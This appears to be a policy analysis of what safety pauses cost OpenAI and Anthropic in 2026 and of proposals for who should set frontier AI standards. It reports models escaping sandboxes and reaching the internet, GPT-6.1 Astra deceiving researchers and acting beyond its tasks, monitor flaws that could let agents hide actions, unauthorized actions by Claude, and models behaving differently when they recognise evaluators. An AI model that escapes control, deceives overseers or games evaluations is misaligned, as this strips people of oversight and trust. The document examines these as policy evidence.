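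| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, in September | Both resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic: the first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Due to begin in January 2027 |

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company built an offline environment and had teams of AI agents try to escape from it. The agents found several ways out, including previously unknown software flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these and decided for itself when to resume training.

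Outsiders had limited means to check that decision. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

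Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of loss, because OpenAI had nearly finished the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and its replacement came out between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned date, depending on when in October that was. OpenAI lost sales in those weeks, but the replacement may have been a better product.

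No safety law or regulator required any of these pauses. Most followed an incident or a bad test result, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay in November. Mathur reported this as a delay in training, whereas Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day "cooling-off period" after training, during which it won't use a new model to speed up its research.

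On 12 June 2026, the US government used its export controls to bar people who weren't US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Any sales lost as a result are a cost of national security policy, not of the state safety laws.

### What a delay might cost

Neither company has said how much revenue its pauses cost, so the best anyone can do is work through an example. Assume that a developer earns $60 billion a year and that a new model would add 10 percent, or $6 billion. Each month of delay then defers $500 million of sales. At the same rate, the lengths of the actual pauses would correspond to these sums:

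| Delay to the release | Sales deferred |
|---|---|
| 11 days | $180 million |
| Two weeks | $230 million |
| One month | $500 million |
| Six weeks | $690 million |

The developer may get most of this money later. Suppose each model stays on sale for six months before the next one replaces it. If the next model arrives on its original date, the delayed one is on sale for only five months, and the developer loses the $500 million. If the next model is also a month late, the delayed one earns its full $3 billion, but a month later. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, waiting a month for $3 billion costs only about $25 million.

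Losing customers could cost the developer far more than the delay itself. If 2 percent of its existing business went to a rival for a year, the developer would lose $1.2 billion. How much business it loses depends on what competitors do during the delay. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. In August, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone.

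A pause in training also doesn't delay the release by the same amount. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests during its two-week pause in August, so engineers may have recovered some of the time. But many tasks involving Astra stayed on hold after the pause ended, because staff first had to move them to more secure systems. Multiplying the length of a pause by monthly revenue could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its cost.

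Even the smallest sum in the table is far larger than the estimated cost of paperwork. If a law made developers wait 60 to 90 days between generations, as Amodei suggests, the deferred sales in this example would be $1 billion to $1.5 billion per generation. But a developer could use the time to prepare its next model, and it would lose fewer customers to rivals if they had to wait too.

### Weaker commitments

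Firms can also reduce the cost of a requirement by getting it relaxed, or by relaxing it themselves if it is voluntary. In December 2025, eight of the twelve published safety policies included conditions for halting the development of a model. Meta, for example, said it would stop if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company couldn't reduce. Anthropic's policy was also among the eight, but in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

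Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its training that summer. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. Anthropic's conduct was therefore stricter than its new policy required. Still, the old pledge let outsiders compare the company's behaviour with a promise it had made in advance. When a company pauses at its own discretion, nobody can say whether it should have stopped earlier or for longer.

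OpenAI, by contrast, is expanding its safeguards. Its policy already required safeguards during the development of a model with critical capabilities, and in August the company said it would revise the policy to cover all of training. Its monitoring had focused on the training and internal uses the company thought most dangerous, but now covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which the more capable models use tools.

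Governments have also loosened requirements. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The delay let companies that hadn't yet prepared put off the expense, but gave no benefit to those that had prepared early. Low compliance spending in 2026 is partly a result of such delays, so it doesn't prove that companies found cheaper ways to comply.

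### Why fast growth proves little

Revenue at the leading AI companies grew very quickly in 2026, and in November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Demand for AI was also growing quickly, so a rule could have cost OpenAI a billion dollars in sales and the company would still have grown. Nobody knows how much the companies would have earned without the new rules, so their growth doesn't show that the rules were harmless. Britain's minimum wage also rose during a period of strong job growth, which would have made any job losses it caused harder to detect.

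The companies' revenue also can't show whether the rules discouraged anyone else. A start-up that the rules deterred from training a large model has no revenue to lose, like the apps that developers didn't launch after the GDPR. Conversely, if revenue growth slows in 2027, opponents may blame regulation when the cause could be a shortage of chips or customers spending less for other reasons.

In any case, the 2026 figures can't show the effect of New York's and Illinois's laws, which hadn't yet come into force.

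## Who sets and revises the requirements for frontier AI

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause training and when their safeguards were good enough to resume. British employers don't get to choose the minimum wage, because the Low Pay Commission recommends a figure every year and the government usually makes it law. Frontier AI has no real equivalent of the commission, since the official bodies that existed by December 2026 mostly advise on which models the rules should cover and how to test them, not on how safe a model has to be.

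### Official bodies in Europe and California

In June 2026 the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members of a scientific panel and an advisory forum, ten months after the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Independent chairs had already drafted the EU's code of practice, and California's S.B. 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions:

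| | Who takes part | What they can do | How often | Must they consider cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Advise on tests and on which models need stricter rules, and warn of dangers | As needed | No |
| EU advisory forum | 174 members from business, civil society and universities, plus five permanent members | Give opinions when EU officials ask | At least two meetings a year | No |
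| EU code of practice | Independent chairs, with comments from hundreds of participants | Describe one way to comply | No fixed date for revision | Not formally |
| S.B. 53 review | California's Department of Technology | Recommend new definitions to legislators | Every year | No |

Companies can still bring up cost in the forum or in comments on the code. But if cost is not a formal factor in the decision, they have reason to attack the evidence instead, as happened with EPA's air quality limits.

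The scientific panel has the strongest powers. If most of its members suspect that a model poses a concrete danger across the EU, they can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office. The office can then demand documents, test the model and ask the developer to make changes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a third of the members can also request information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse the request.

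*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) bars panel members from working for an AI company during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban doesn't cover past jobs. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests, so an expert may have to prepare an unrequested alert unpaid. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models. The meeting took place about three months after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

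The advisory forum has less influence, because it gives opinions only when the Commission or the board representing member states requests them. It also started late. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* criticizes the Commission for taking nine months to choose members after applications closed, which caused the forum to miss consultations on important guidelines in early 2026.

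The chairs who drafted the code of practice had no financial interests in the industry, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The EU AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage revisions "as appropriate" but sets no date for them. Companies that signed the code discuss it with officials in a taskforce, which had met four times by August 2026, according to the European Commission.

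The threshold for the EU's stricter rules, 10²⁵ operations, also has no regular review, though *Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to change it when technological progress makes this necessary. *Article 112* requires a yearly check of the lists of banned and high-risk uses, but the first full review of the law isn't due until August 2029. A narrower report, due a year earlier, must include the number of companies that have entered the market and how many of them are small. This is the closest the article comes to a check on whether compliance costs deter newcomers.

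S.B. 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on these definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider federal and international thresholds, the views of interested groups, and how easily a company can tell whether the law covers it. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

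### Who should write the standards

The federal government has no comparable law. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system in which officials examine models before release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says the administration now regularly blocks releases without stating its criteria. Even developers therefore have a reason to want a more predictable procedure, but the main proposals differ on who should run it.

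An industry body could set the rules for frontier AI, as one does for brokerage firms in the United States. These firms must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a government agency. Their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that the same arrangement would suit AI because developers know the most about their models and an industry body can pay higher salaries than the government. Under this proposal, Congress would require the largest developers to join, so none would lose customers by being more careful than its rivals. Thomas would give the job to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group.

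Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July 2026. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whereas the AI body might have a dozen, each very powerful. Thomas would give every member a seat on the board, so with 12 companies, the board would need at least 13 independent directors to outvote them. He thinks the companies would have little chance of using the rules to keep out competitors, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars. That is true of existing rivals, but fixed compliance costs could still seriously burden a newcomer.

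In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy are mainly concerned about letting companies pay for their own standards. They compare this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Under their proposal, only non-industry money would fund the writing of standards, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations.

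Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the neutral funding would come from. The government is an obvious source, but the repeated dismissals of the EPA's scientific advisers show that public funding doesn't prevent political interference.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes that the government write the standards and, at first, do all the checking, because there isn't yet a proper market for private verifiers. Officials would later accredit private firms to check whether developers follow their own safety policies, but the government would always judge whether those policies are good enough.

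A new standard could never allow less protection than the previous one. This would prevent developers from weakening their commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if better methods kept the public just as safe. But safety is so hard to measure that the two sides could argue at length over whether a change reduced it. The standard would draw on what companies have already achieved but could require more. This would help avoid the problem with ACGIH's exposure limits, which closely followed existing industry practice.

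The White House has chosen a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026 the president and six companies signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards.

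The reasoning behind the voluntary accord is that every company is responsible for its own technology, although the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. A voluntary accord can start quickly because it doesn't need Congress. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, so the auditors are due a month before the standards they will need.

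The proposals divide the work as follows:

| | Who writes the standards | Who pays for writing them | Who checks | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Industry body, under a government agency | Developers | Industry body or outside auditors | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A body separate from the evaluators | Non-industry sources | Public-interest institutions | Not specified |
| ARI | Government | Government | Government, later with private verifiers | Yes |
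| White House accord | The companies together | The companies | Company staff and an outside auditor | No |

### What the required level could be

A minimum wage is a single number, but the required level of AI safety could take several forms. The laws use compute thresholds, which are fairly easy to check. These determine which developers must comply, but not how safe their models must be. They also become outdated as engineers learn to train models more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, matching a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ in two years. ARI wants regular reviews of the threshold, and eventually a definition based on what models can do.

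A regulator could instead set a tolerated risk, as OSHA does when it treats one death per thousand workers over a working lifetime as significant. Suppose each developer had to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 a year. Even if the risk stayed constant, a good record would take a very long time to prove this. The number of catastrophe-free years needed for 95 percent confidence is n in this equation:

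(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05

The answer is about 3,000 years for one developer, or 250 years for a dozen. A regulator would therefore have to rely on tests and expert judgement, and companies could dispute both.

A committee could also set the required level as a depth of audit. It could require the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance now, and a higher one once that becomes feasible. But a thorough audit only reveals how a company behaves, so someone must still decide what behaviour is acceptable. Auditors also haven't agreed on what a rigorous audit involves. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) interviews Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none.

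### A third of the research budget

The last option is to require a minimum share of spending on safety. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the EU's scientific panel, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers in calling on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Their proposal was voluntary, but a regulator could make it a requirement.

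A company that spends a third of its research budget on safety spends half as much on safety as on all its other AI research. Suppose a developer starts with $1 billion for safety and $8 billion for other research. It could reach a third in several ways:

| How the company reaches a third | Safety | Other AI research | New safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves money from other research | $3bn | $6bn | $2bn |
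| Raises new money | $4bn | $8bn | $3bn |
| Relabels other research as safety | $3bn | $6bn | None |
| Moves other research into the product budget | $1bn | $2bn | None |

Relabelling would be easy because much of the work has more than one purpose. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and more useful to customers. Better computer security protects the public from stolen models and the company from stolen trade secrets. Thomas mentions a minimum share of revenue, which is harder to manipulate because accountants already audit revenue. But a developer with rich investors and few customers would have to spend almost nothing.

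Even real spending on safety is an imperfect measure of it. If better detectors halved the cost of OpenAI's monitoring, its models would be no more dangerous, but the company might fall below the share it is required to spend on safety. In Gan's model of a race between developers, requiring them to use a share of their compute for safety reduced the danger less than limiting their speed did, because they used the rest of their compute to build more powerful models.

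A spending floor doesn't require a regulator to know which safety methods will work, and it prevents a developer from gaining an advantage by neglecting safety research altogether. It would be more useful alongside tests and audits than in place of them.

### Keeping up with new models

The Low Pay Commission finished collecting evidence in June 2026 for a minimum wage that will apply until March 2028, 21 months later. If a developer releases a model every six months, a safety standard set on that timetable would still apply after the developer had released three more models since the evidence was collected.

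FINRA deals with this by separating small changes from large ones. Small changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the government has 60 days to reverse them. Large ones often take a few months. Thomas would treat updates to AI tests as small changes. But a slightly harder test could stop a company from releasing a model, so the two sides would probably argue about which changes are small.

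ARI would keep a fixed review cycle and add faster ways to respond between reviews. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their research is done by AI, and within four business days of any major change. In an emergency, the government could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. Nguyen and colleagues would have evaluators approve a developer's safety process and its continuous monitoring, instead of certifying one version of a model that will soon change.

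Faster revision also adds costs. American nuclear builders couldn't learn from earlier plants because the requirements kept changing, and AI developers could have to redo their tests each time a standard changed. Keeping the process stable while updating the tests is likely to cost less than writing new rules for every generation of models.

### Finding independent experts

Strict independence rules shrink an already small pool of experts. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships and stable careers for public evaluators, noting that people who can test frontier models increasingly work for private companies. Thomas would instead borrow staff from the developers to help write audit rules. Employees of chemical companies once drafted ACGIH's exposure limits for their employers' products, which is a good reason to have someone else write the rules while still letting company experts explain their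 evidence.

Auditors can also lose their independence after they start work. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their findings. Chiodo warns that the evaluators could become friends with the people they are meant to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic could remove confidential information from the evaluators' reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial and political interests to influence what it removes.

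ARI would collect audit fees in a government-run fund, rotate the auditors and limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer. That limit can't be very strict because there are so few developers. If an auditor's only clients are six developers, at least one of them must provide at least a sixth of the auditor's income.

### Learning from few incidents

Even an independent body needs evidence, and the companies hold most of it. Nguyen and colleagues say evaluators currently get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. They want companies to commit money and access together for several years, so that companies can't quietly withdraw either of them.

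Access to a model may not be enough if it behaves differently during a test. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that models changed their behaviour slightly depending on who they appeared to be talking to, and tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder for evaluators to detect.

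The Low Pay Commission could raise the minimum wage a little and look for job losses the next year. A body that tightened or relaxed an AI safety standard might see no catastrophe either way, and so learn little. It could instead count less serious incidents, such as models breaking out of test environments. But the count might rise only because companies had become better at detecting and reporting incidents, just as recorded injuries can rise after a safety inspection.
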